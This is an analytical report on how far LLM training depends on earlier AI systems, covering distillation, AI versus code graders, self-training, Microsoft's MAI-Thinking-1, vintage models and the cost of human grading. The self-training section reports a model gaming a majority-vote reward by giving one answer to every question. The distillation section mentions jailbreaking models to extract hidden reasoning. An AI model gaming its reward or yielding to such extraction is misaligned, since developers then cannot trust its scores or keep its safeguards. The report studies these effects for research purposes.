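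*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, directly compares four starting models trained with RL on the same problems and with the same AI grader. On AIME 2024, an OctoThinker model with 8 billion weights rose from 0.8% to 18.3%, Qwen2.5-7B from 8.0% to 15.5%, and Qwen3-4B from 12.5% to 22.7%. A version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba had already trained to reason rose from 71.9% to 81.1%, though that run also allowed much longer answers, which probably helped. RL added 7.5 to 17.5 points to each model's score, while the starting scores differed by as much as 71 points.

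This limits what RL experiments can show about AI help in general, because they remove it only from the last stage of training. If AI systems wrote much of the late pretraining text, as they did for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model can do well with code-checked rewards and still depend heavily on earlier AI. This problem affects R1-Zero less than most, because DeepSeek deliberately put no synthetic data into V3-Base, although some of the web pages it collected contained answers from OpenAI's models.

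### Imitating AI-written solutions

DeepSeek also compared imitation with RL on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, code and science, with no examples to imitate. The other had only SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's training.

| Test | RL only | Imitation of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA | 55.0 | 62.1 |
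| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Imitation did better on all four tests, by 25.6 points on AIME. It also worked on smaller models. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME after imitating R1, about three times the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger chat model. DeepSeek concludes that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match imitation.

So a developer with a small model and access to a stronger one loses a lot by giving up AI-written solutions. But R1 had no stronger reasoning model to copy. Its family reached that level through RL on a very large base model, and the experiment mostly measures how well the result carries over to smaller models. A frontier developer also has no stronger model to copy, so the 25-point gap is weak evidence of how much it would lose.

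It is harder to judge whether people could write the solutions instead. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that models distilled from high-quality AI output consistently beat models trained directly on human-written data, but it gives no scores for the comparison. Its explanation is that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model benefits from seeing. A textbook solution to the staircase problem would go straight from the path length to the factors of 289, whereas R1's version rechecks its algebra and then confirms that n = 12 gives 145. People could write like this if asked, so testing whether they could replace the AI would require comparing AI solutions with equally long human ones that keep the false starts. Nobody appears to have produced such human solutions on a scale close to that of OpenThoughts 3, which has 1.2 million prompts.

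### AI-written problems against human-written ones

Comparing AI-written with human-written problems is easier than comparing solutions, because people have already written so many problems. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write training tasks from only a description of the kind of task and some retrieved reference passages. GPT-4o answered each question several times and kept the most common answer as the answer key. It then wrote harder versions of the questions that the model being trained could solve and easier versions of those it couldn't. The team chose 500 questions from the full set, favouring those the model only occasionally got right.

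They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 500 AI-written questions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. It scored 91.7%, against 88.8% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. RL on the full human-written training set of more than 7,000 problems gave about the same result, and adding 100 human examples to the AI-written ones raised the score by only 0.4 points. The AI-written questions were therefore a good replacement for human ones, but a developer who had the human questions would have lost little by using those instead. However, GSM8K is an easy test, and scores around 90% leave little room for a difference to show.

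Aggarwal and colleagues used harder material. They built their AI-written set from 9,573 topics in the official subject classifications for mathematics and physics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 383,000 graduate-level problems on these topics and answered each one eight times. The team kept the 248,748 problems for which at least five of the eight answers agreed and that passed several other filters. The human-written set, DeepScaleR, comes mostly from maths contests.

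With GPT-OSS-120B grading in both cases, Qwen3-4B's average score across all the tests rose from 13.3 to 31.8 after training on the AI-written problems and to 30.5 after training on the human-written ones. Training on the AI-written problems led to higher scores on questions whose answers are formulas, as the team had intended. Training on the human-written contest problems led to a slightly higher score on AIME 2024, at 24.2% against 22.7%. For contest-style maths, at least, it seems to matter little who wrote the problems, but that may not hold in fields where people have never written thousands of problems with answers.

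### Code checks against AI graders

The same study measured how well graders agreed with people and what happened when a model trained on their scores. The code check was math-verify, a widely used program that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equal but often fails on formulas. In the study's examples, rule-based checking did not recognize −4ni and −4in as the same answer, or two infinite products that differed only in the letter used for the counting variable.

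The team collected 200 cases in which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched the key. Two people judged each case, and the team kept the 168 on which both people agreed. Their verdict matched o3's in 94% of these and math-verify's in 6%. Because the set contains only disputes, these figures do not measure how often math-verify is wrong in ordinary use. It is probably rarely wrong about simple numerical answers. Other models did about as well as o3 on the same cases. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the people 95% of the time, and the small Qwen3-4B did so 92% of the time.

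The training experiment is more informative. The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set of problems with three different graders: math-verify, GPT-OSS-120B, and general-verifier, a small model with 1.5 billion weights that its developers trained specifically to compare answers.

| Training problems | math-verify | general-verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems, mostly with numerical answers | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
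| AI-written problems with formulas as answers | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

*Average score across all tests. The untrained model scored 13.3.*

When the answers were mostly numbers, the choice of grader changed the results by less than two points. When they were formulas, training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader scored about 15 points higher than training with the code check. The small AI grader did worse than the code check and left the model weaker than before training, even though it had agreed with people in 83% of the disputed cases. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepted 14 wrong answers in that test, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2. RL trains a model to produce whatever its grader accepts, so even a modest error rate can make the model much worse. A developer with only weak AI graders might get better results without an AI grader.

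Another way around the problem is to ask for answers that are easy to check. The team generated questions on the same topics with numbers instead of formulas as answers, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on those alone. The average was 31.2, almost the same as for the formula questions. Training on multiple-choice questions gave a much lower average, about 25, probably because the model learned to work backwards from the options.

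A second set of experiments in the study removes the answer key as well. The model in training was Qwen3-1.7B, and the main grader was Qwen3-32B. The team first trained the grader on the small model's answers to a set of problems. GPT-OSS-120B marked each answer right or wrong, and Qwen3-32B was rewarded for giving the same mark. The table shows the small model's average score on five maths contests, which was 35.2 before training.

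| 3,000 training problems | Code check with answer key | AI grader with answer key | AI grader without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for code to check | 39.6 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| Hard for code to check | 35.7 | 43.2 | 43.4 |

The near-zero gain in the bottom-left result was almost guaranteed, because the team defined "hard to check" as problems whose answers math-verify could not confirm. The difference between the best result with code, 39.6, and the best with an AI grader, 43.4, is a fairer measure of what a developer without AI graders would lose. The code check delivered a little over half of the available improvement.

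The AI grader did just as well without an answer key as with one, which matters where no one knows the answers in advance. The type of grader also made a difference. Three older reward models, which return a number without reasoning first, gave results between 29.8 and 36.1 on the hard-to-check problems, and one of them made the model being trained worse.

### Models that teach themselves

A model might be able to replace outside AI graders by grading its own answers. In one run, the Meta team had Qwen3-1.7B do this without an answer key, and its average still rose from 35.2 to 38.8, about what the code check achieved on easy problems.

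Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the grader with a vote. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answers each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matches the most common answer scores 1. Suppose fourteen attempts at the staircase problem give 12 and the other eighteen give many different answers. The fourteen score 1, as they would with an answer key. But if the other eighteen all make the same mistake, they score 1 instead. The method relies on right answers agreeing more often than wrong ones do.

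The team compared RL using voting with ordinary RL on known answers, using three sets of training problems and testing on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another contest. On two of the sets, voting did as well as known answers and roughly doubled the base model's accuracy. On the third and largest, with 17,398 contest problems, voting did as well for 400 to 600 steps and reached about three quarters of the final score from known answers, but then its accuracy collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the smaller sets when training with voting continued for more than two passes through the data.

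When the model collapsed, its training reward shot up. It had learned to get full marks by giving the same final answer to every question, after a string of more or less random text. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this follows from the rule itself, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. They suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to identify when performance peaks. Self-grading then needs no outside AI, but it still needs some outside check. Moonshot used a similar arrangement for K2, continuing to train its critic on tasks that code can mark.

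Guo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version, could write training tasks for its own base model, and that the resulting model was stronger than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because the tasks came from a finished model in the same family, the result is evidence that a developer can do without a stronger outside model, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without any earlier model. Guo and colleagues also say their method may need a starting model that already checks its work and backtracks.

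*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation (Yang, 2026), describes a pretraining method that starts with a fixed amount of human text and has the model generate more text from it to train on. Unlike Moonshot's rewriting and NVIDIA's use of Qwen3, the method uses no finished, instruction-tuned model. Yang finds that it improves the model's basic abilities in a comparison matched for computing power. A developer short of human text could therefore try this method even without an earlier AI system.

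### Which help could go

For problems with short, definite answers, removing the AI help seems to cause only a small loss. The Qwen3-4B-Base run that combined human-written contest problems with a code check used no AI-written tasks or AI grader in its RL. It averaged 28.7, compared with 31.8 for the run with both kinds of AI help. The starting score was 13.3, so the run without AI help made 83% of the gain. The same approach worked at a much larger scale for R1-Zero, which had better maths scores than a conventionally trained model from the same base. Programming contests are similar, except that someone has to write good tests.

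All of these models are smaller or older than the frontier models of 2026. R1-Zero, by far the largest, dates from January 2025. A stronger model needs harder problems to learn anything, and the supply of hard problems with human-written answers is limited, so the 83% could be lower at the frontier. It could also be higher, if a large base model needs less help from its graders than a small one does. These experiments don't show which is the case.

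AI graders were clearly better than code at grading answers that are definite but hard for code to recognize. In one experiment, rewriting the questions to ask for a number removed nearly all of the difference, but that only works for questions that have a numerical version. Questions that ask for a proof usually don't, so code can't check the answer unless someone writes the proof in a form that a proof checker can read.

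No experiment here offers a tested substitute for AI help on open-ended work such as the tentacles poem. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts and found that a reasoning AI grader beat an older-style reward model, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 decided which answers were better. No run here had people do the grading at the same scale and also judge the result. DeepSeek's experience suggests that AI graders don't fully solve the problem either. *DeepSeek-R1* describes AI checking as reliable for answers of a phrase or a sentence and much less so for long-form writing. For tasks without a reliable score, DeepSeek had people create examples and used RL only briefly.

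Long software tasks are also untested. R1-Zero solved 43.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports, and V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek had done little RL on such tasks because each attempt took a long time to check.

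## Developers and models that did without some of the help

Some developers have chosen to give up part of the AI help. Microsoft did so with a large reasoning model in June 2026, as have several research groups with models trained only on old books and newspapers. These cases show which kinds of help developers manage to drop and which they keep even when they are trying to avoid AI. They aren't controlled experiments, because the developers also differ in budget, data and model size.

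### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion weights and uses about 35 billion of them for each token, roughly as many as DeepSeek's R1 uses. Microsoft AI says in *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* that it avoided distillation from other companies' models because a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. It also concedes that distillation is faster.

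According to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, the company used no text written by language models in the 30 trillion tokens of pretraining or the 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training that followed. By comparison, NVIDIA reported that about 46% of the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra was synthetic. Microsoft AI also used no public training data sets, many of which contain AI output. RL then started from a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning, as with R1-Zero.

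Other AI systems still helped choose the text used to train MAI-Thinking-1, though they did not write it. Microsoft used a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba to find near-duplicate documents and to produce the features that other programs relied on to sort web pages. A larger Qwen3 model scored web pages about code, following instructions that Microsoft had tuned on about 2,000 human labels. For science pages, a language model marked every section of each document "keep" or "remove" but could not add words.

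AI did much more of the work in preparing the RL tasks. For maths and science, Microsoft collected questions from textbooks, academic papers, forums and contests. Language models found the questions in the scanned text, matched them with answers printed elsewhere in the book, and removed those that nobody could check. A third of the problems were originally proofs. Microsoft did not want to depend on a stronger AI judge to mark them, so it had a language model rewrite each one as a question with a definite answer. The model did this three times, and the pipeline dropped any problem whose three versions did not agree. The whole process produced more than five million problems.

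Some of the printed answers were wrong, and Zhipu had dealt with this by checking that a stronger model could reach the printed answer. Microsoft had four models of differing strength attempt each problem several times. When the strongest one rarely matched the printed answer, an AI judge compared that model's most common answer with the printed one, without being told which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, Microsoft threw the problem out. This method needs a judge that can recognize the better of two answers, but not a model that can reliably solve the problem.

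The software tasks began with 102 million pull requests, or proposed code changes, on GitHub. About 4.87 million were suitable and linked to a reported issue. An AI agent read each repository, tried to run the project in a container, and succeeded for 2.08 million. After Microsoft confirmed that the tests failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, and reran everything in its training system, 265,617 tasks remained, or 5.5% of the 4.87 million. Agents also rewrote vague problem descriptions (some were little more than "fix things") and generated new bugs for projects that ran properly but had poor tests.

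People wrote the original bug reports and fixes, but the pipeline relied on AI so heavily that its speed was limited mainly by language-model capacity rather than ordinary computing. With 12 million tokens a minute available, it produced about 20 environments a minute that passed grading, using up to 600,000 tokens for each, although the system had already processed most of the input and could reuse it.

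For general tool use, such as booking travel or managing stock, AI wrote most of the material. Microsoft's pipeline generated more than 150 simulated services and 130,000 tasks from plain-English descriptions, along with their databases, tools and user requests. People built some other environments by hand.

Microsoft used both people and AI to grade answers. It trained its main reward model only on comparisons by human annotators, whereas DeepSeek had used V3's judgments. But when Microsoft checked the reward model's scores against a safety judge, 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy had received at least 3 out of 5. An AI safety judge therefore now screens answers first, and unsafe ones get the minimum score however well written they are. Other AI judges grade style, factual accuracy and whether the model followed instructions, and one checks maths answers that code cannot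 confirm. Microsoft doesn't name the models behind most of these judges, so some could be another company's. A ban on distillation doesn't rule that out, because the model being trained receives a judge's verdict rather than text to imitate.

Microsoft also relied on earlier versions of its own model. When a training run crashed, or a better pretrained model became available, it used SFT to train a fresh copy on about a million of the model's successful solutions. It trained separate specialists for science, for agent work, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them in the same way. Bouchard points out in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* that this self-distillation and the synthetic environments make Microsoft's claim narrower than it may sound.

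The model did well on maths, scoring 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows results on harder or more practical tests. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers' announcements, and a dash means the developer published no score.

| Test (score out of 100) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5.1 |
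|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (maths contest) | 84.9 | — | — | 92.7 | 95.2 | 82.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 87.7 | — | — | 89.6 | 93.5 | — |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real bug reports) | 73.5 | 80.8 | — | 80.2 | 80.6 | — |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
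| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 69.0 |

MAI-Thinking-1 was a few points behind the strongest models on most of these tests and far behind on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft had built no training tasks like those in Terminal-Bench, which probably explains the large gap there more than the lack of distillation does. Microsoft also had people compare answers to 1,276 everyday requests. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred Opus 4.6 to it by 52% to 43%. These comparisons are with models from the first half of 2026, and the strongest models have improved since.

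### Access to stronger models

People most often accuse Chinese developers of taking the same help that Microsoft refused. According to Lambert, the usual charge is that Chinese models distill from GPT or Claude. He reports that now that the companies selling those models hide the full reasoning, some distillers have turned to more aggressive jailbreaking (tricking a model into revealing text that its developer wants hidden), which he calls controversial.

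The accusation conflates several kinds of access, and some matter more than others. A developer can train on a stronger model's full reasoning or only on its final answers. It can also use the stronger model without copying any text, as Zhipu did when it used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to confirm that hard problems were solvable. None of these leaves an obvious trace in the finished model. Text from another company's chatbot can also get into the training data by accident, so a model calling itself ChatGPT isn't proof of deliberate copying.

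Microsoft, a well-funded developer, trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling from anyone else's models, so it offers a rough comparison with the Chinese models. It was 2 to 6 points behind the three Chinese models on GPQA and 3 to 6 behind on SWE-Bench Pro, and it beat GLM-5.1 on the maths contest. Even if distillation explained all of these gaps, it would account for only a small part of the Chinese models' scores. The gaps could still matter commercially, because a few points near the top of a test can represent months of work.

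The comparison could understate or overstate the benefit of distillation. Microsoft pretrained on 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips, and its largest RL job used 4,864 of the newer GB300. Chinese developers work under American export controls on such chips. If they had less computing power and still scored higher, distillation may have helped them more than the gaps suggest. But this was Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model, and some of its shortfall may come from inexperience. Model size may also explain part of it, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses about 49 billion weights per token, 1.4 times as many as Microsoft's model.

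The pretrained models are easier to compare, since a developer can test them before any RL. Microsoft measured how well each one predicted four sets of text that it had kept out of training, including its own internal code and questions commissioned from outside suppliers. MAI-Base-1, its pretrained model, did better on all four than the pretrained versions of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and worse than V4 Pro. So leaving out synthetic text at this stage did no obvious harm. But a model trained only on human text has an advantage at predicting human text, and the test doesn't measure how well a model reasons.

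Published methods also make it harder to compare companies. Microsoft borrowed from its competitors: its RL procedure is a modified version of DeepSeek's, its first standing instruction to the model came from DeepSeek's R1 paper, and its reward for keeping the thinking in one language resembles DeepSeek's. Skilled staff also carry methods between companies without copying any model's output. Distilling from a competitor provides help beyond all this, but comparing companies can't isolate how much it adds.

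Isolating the effect of distillation would require comparing the same developer with and without access to the stronger model. DeepSeek's comparison of imitation with RL came close, but it used a model much smaller than R1. Distillation probably matters less to a developer that has nearly caught up, because the teacher can solve fewer problems that the developer's own model can't.

### Models trained only on old text

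A developer can be much more certain of avoiding AI-written text by training only on text from before computers. Researchers call the resulting models vintage or history language models. They want them mainly for studying the past, or for testing whether a model can arrive at discoveries made after its training text ends. These models also show how much of a modern assistant a developer can build from human writing.

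The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares it with a "modern twin" that has the same design and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on web text. The twin did better on standard tests, even after the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the difference comes from poorly scanned text. A model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text, so a model trained on these transcriptions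 can still learn from an earlier AI system's output.

Talkie's developers ran short of human material during post-training. They began with old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, and turned them into pairs of instructions and responses. A cookbook, for instance, supplies both a dish to ask for and the instructions for making it. This taught talkie the basic form of an exchange, but it was still bad at following instructions.

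The team then used modern AI to train talkie further. They generated practice requests, had talkie answer them, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers. Over this training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6 to smooth out remaining faults. An earlier version with 7 billion weights came out of the AI-judged stage writing in numbered lists like an online article. Nobody had trained it on such articles, and it had written every answer itself, but the judge's ratings had still shaped its style.

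In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep modern AI out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They built its example answers from passages in historical documents. Each answer could contain only words from its source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou", and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule.

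Claude Opus wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The team then used the 1,000 examples to train TypewriterLM to write questions in its own period style, which produced 287,860 more question-and-answer pairs. The team otherwise used modern AI only to select texts, with a language model ranking the candidates for the first set and filtering the second.

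Even with this little modern help, the version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set did about as well as talkie on three of four measures in a test of following format instructions, though talkie itself followed only 22.6% of the instructions under strict marking. Talkie was much better at recalling history. Asked about events before its cutoff, it gave the right year and real information for 34.5%, up from 2.9% before post-training, while TypewriterLM went from 0.9% to 6.2%. Talkie is bigger and was trained on nearly five times as much text, so this doesn't show that Claude's help caused the gap. Talkie may also have learned some of the facts from its conversations with Claude.

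Levine and colleagues hope that future vintage models can act as their own judges, which would remove modern AI from the process altogether. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. If Lambert is right about when models became usable judges, such a model may not quite be able to judge itself.

None of these models reasons at length before answering, and nobody has trained one with anything like R1's RL. When Levine and colleagues gave vintage models example programs in Python and a hundred attempts at each new problem, the correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Vintage models therefore show what human text can supply for a basic assistant, but provide little evidence about frontier reasoning.

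### AI-written text on the web

A developer that trains on recent web pages gets some help from earlier AI systems, even if it doesn't seek any. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages that included answers from OpenAI's models. Pretraining on such pages amounts to a weak form of distillation.

Lambert's derivation shows why. Let q be the probabilities that the AI author of a page assigned to each possible next token, and p the probabilities of the model now reading that page. The average training loss on the author's text is

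H(q, p) = H(q) + D(q‖p),

where H(q) is the author's own unpredictability and D(q‖p) measures how far the reader's probabilities are from the author's. The reader can't change H(q), so the only way to lower the loss is to move towards the author. Suppose that at some point in a solution the author writes "wait" 30% of the time and "so" 70%. A reader that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the reader also arrives at 30% and 70%. Distillation by SFT minimizes the same quantity, using text that the developer requested instead of text that it happened to find.

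The effect depends on how much of the text is AI-written. If one in ten of the passages that reach this point come from that AI, which writes "wait" 30% of the time, and the rest come from people, who write it 2% of the time, the best prediction is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%, more than double the human rate. AI-written text is also more common in some kinds of pages than others. A page with a question and a long, orderly answer is much more likely to be AI-written than a page from a novel, so a model can learn an AI's manner of answering from a small fraction of its training text.

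Microsoft treated AI-written text in its web data as a serious problem. The data runs up to September 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. Microsoft used an AI-text detector and human inspection of the results to find sites with a lot of AI-written content, then removed those sites. It also excluded Hugging Face, where people share models and data sets, and similar sites. AI-written pages on mostly human-written sites could still get through these filters, and Microsoft gives no figure for how much AI text it removed or how much remains.

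Code is probably the bigger gap. It made up 54.6% of MAI-Base-1's pretraining tokens and extended to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The filters Microsoft lists for GitHub code use file names and locations to remove files that build tools generate. They wouldn't catch code that a programmer accepted from an assistant, which looks like any other code.

The vintage models suggest how hard it is to clean a large collection completely. Their developers only had to remove text from after a certain date, which is often identifiable because it mentions later events. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany still got into Talkie. Information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM because a journal's later volumes were filed under its starting date, which was before 1913. AI-written text has no similar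 clue to its origin, so filters are likely to miss more of it.

It's hard to say how much this accidental help matters. We can't measure it from the gap between talkie and its modern twin, since web text differs from old books in almost every other way as well. A better comparison would use two models with the same design, one trained on web text up to 2021 and the other on web text up to 2024. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which other researchers built for financial forecasting. These models have at most 4 billion weights, and the later ones would also have been trained on more human writing about maths, code and AI, but they come closer to isolating the effect than anything else here.

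### Rebuilding a frontier model without the help

None of the cases here avoided help from earlier AI systems entirely. R1-Zero came closest, but even its base model had read some AI-written text. Microsoft gave up distillation from competitors and AI-written pretraining text, and its model still came within a few points of strong models from the same months on most tests. This result doesn't show how much extra time or computing that choice required, or whether the same recipe would work at the frontier of late 2026.

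Developers who did without some AI help mostly avoided using AI to write the text that their models imitate. They still used it to sort documents, check tasks and judge answers, and the TypewriterLM team did so even while banning modern words. AI-written text is easier to replace because people have already written an enormous stock of books, code and solved problems. But a new model's answers have to be judged as it produces them during training, millions of times over, so a developer who refuses AI for that job needs either code that can do it or a great many people.

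## What it would take for people to do the same work

The labour cost of human grading depends on how many answers need a score, how long each takes to grade and what graders earn. Published training reports and labelling projects give rough values for all three.

### Grading every answer by hand

NVIDIA reported a million new RL tasks for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and DeepSeek's procedure has the model answer each question 16 times. A run that combined the two would produce 16 million answers.

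The time per answer comes from two OpenAI projects. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of AI-written maths solutions as right, wrong or neutral. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 usable labels. In one example record, a labeller took 278 seconds to find the first error in a solution. The other project is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the first training stage, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gives a total of about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Even if the contractors had spent all of that time on ranking, they would have averaged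 about 5.6 minutes per answer, so five minutes is a fair figure for short answers.

For pay, Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, cite rates for data annotation of about $1 to $50 an hour. Taking the top of that range and a working year of 2,000 hours:

1,000,000 tasks × 16 answers × 5 minutes ≈ 1.33 million hours ≈ 670 person-years ≈ $67 million.

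That is about $4 an answer, which fits Lambert's estimate of $1 to more than $10 for a human comparison.

Five minutes is too short to grade professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from the real work of 44 occupations, experts compared finished products such as reports and slide decks. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. The table shows both speeds for three sizes of run, assuming people grade every answer.

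| Run | Answers | At 5 minutes each | At an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 46,080 | 2 person-years, $0.2 million | 23 person-years, $2.3 million |
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million | 220 person-years, $22 million | 2,700 person-years, $270 million |
| A million tasks, 16 answers each | 16 million | 670 person-years, $67 million | 8,000 person-years, $800 million |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The model's RL run could be so short partly because Microsoft had first trained it on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Without AI-written examples, a developer would probably need a much longer run, and so more grading.

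Whether these sums are affordable depends on the developer. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on computing for R1 after pretraining, and even the five-minute estimate for R1-Zero is about 75 times that. But Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing in January 2025 that companies were working to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At that scale, $67 million is a moderate extra cost, while $800 million could double the budget.

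### Writing the examples and the tasks

R1's second round of supervised fine-tuning used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4,000 words each at three quarters of a word per token. Kandpal and Raffel assume that people write 30 words a minute, a typing speed that leaves almost no time to think. At that speed, each example would take 2.2 hours and the whole set 1.8 million hours, or about 900 person-years. This would cost $90 million at $50 an hour. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing to create the same data.

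Kandpal and Raffel's own comparison suggests that estimates based on typing speed greatly understate the cost of careful writing. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce, or about 80 cents a word. At that price, R1's examples would cost $2.6 billion.

However, about 600,000 of the examples came from an earlier version of R1 itself. The other 178,000 were general requests with much shorter answers. Having people replace only those, writing as fast as they can type, would take about 53 person-years and $5 million. Allowing the developer to train on its own model's correct answers therefore cuts the cost by a factor of 17.

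Having people replace the AI-written pretraining text is the least realistic part. Typing Nemotron 3 Ultra's roughly nine trillion synthetic tokens would take almost two million person-years and cost $14 billion, even at the $3.85 an hour that Kandpal and Raffel use, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. No developer would do this when it could train on existing human-written text, as Microsoft did.

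People would also have to write tasks. Each GDPval task includes a finished piece of work by an expert, which takes about seven hours on average. At that rate, a million new tasks would take 3,500 person-years and $350 million, about five times the cost of grading the answers at five minutes each. The tasks would also need rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's medical test, HealthBench. Writing rubrics for a million tasks would take 200 projects of that size. But a developer can reuse tasks and rubrics in later runs, while every new answer needs a new grade.

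### Waiting for the scores

Hiring more people can't remove the delay. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours, so each of the 10,400 steps took 69 seconds on average, including the time to write and score 512 answers. If a person takes five minutes to grade one answer, each step would take at least five minutes, even with a different person grading each answer.

Grading in larger batches reduces the problem. In a run on a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps. If R1-Zero had worked the same way, it would have needed 650 rounds of grading, each with 683 hours of work. About 85 people could grade one round per working day, so the run would take two and a half years. Finishing in the original 198 hours would require more than 2,200 people grading at all times, even if writing the answers took no time. If grading one answer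 takes an hour, each round takes at least an hour, however many people are grading.

Batches can only get so large, because RL works best on answers from something close to the current model. If people take a week to grade a batch, either training pauses until they finish or the scores apply to answers from an older version of the model.

OpenAI tried live human grading in 2019. Scale AI, the labelling company it hired, had to return each label within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, 5.3 million labels would take about 44 days of continuous work. But the labellers were choosing between short continuations of a passage, which is far quicker than checking several thousand words of reasoning.

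Collecting labels quickly also lowered their quality. Scale AI normally sends each task to several people and holds back a batch until it has evidence about who is reliable, which takes days. For OpenAI, it had to return one person's answer immediately and relied on hidden test questions to catch bad labellers. When the task was to pick the most descriptive passage, labellers sped up and quality dipped, because the longest option was usually right and they could earn more by always picking it than by reading.

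OpenAI's account of the same project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that bad labels were sometimes used in training before anyone noticed them. Labellers also preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, and one model copied 98% of its sentences from news articles. The team recommended working in batches, repeatedly collecting labels, training a reward model on them, and running RL with that model frozen. For two tasks about writing style, labels collected entirely before training had worked as well as labels collected during it. Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summaries, though the team warned that much of the difference could be noise.

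### Reward models trained on human labels

A reward model removes most of the delay, because people do the labeling before RL begins and the model then scores answers in seconds. InstructGPT's RL used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. In the 2019 style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough for two million practice answers, or 400 answers per label.

The labour is small too. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model on 66,000 comparisons made by V3. At ten minutes a comparison and $50 an hour, people would have taken 11,000 hours to do the same work, at a cost of $550,000. At an hour a comparison, it would have cost $3.3 million.

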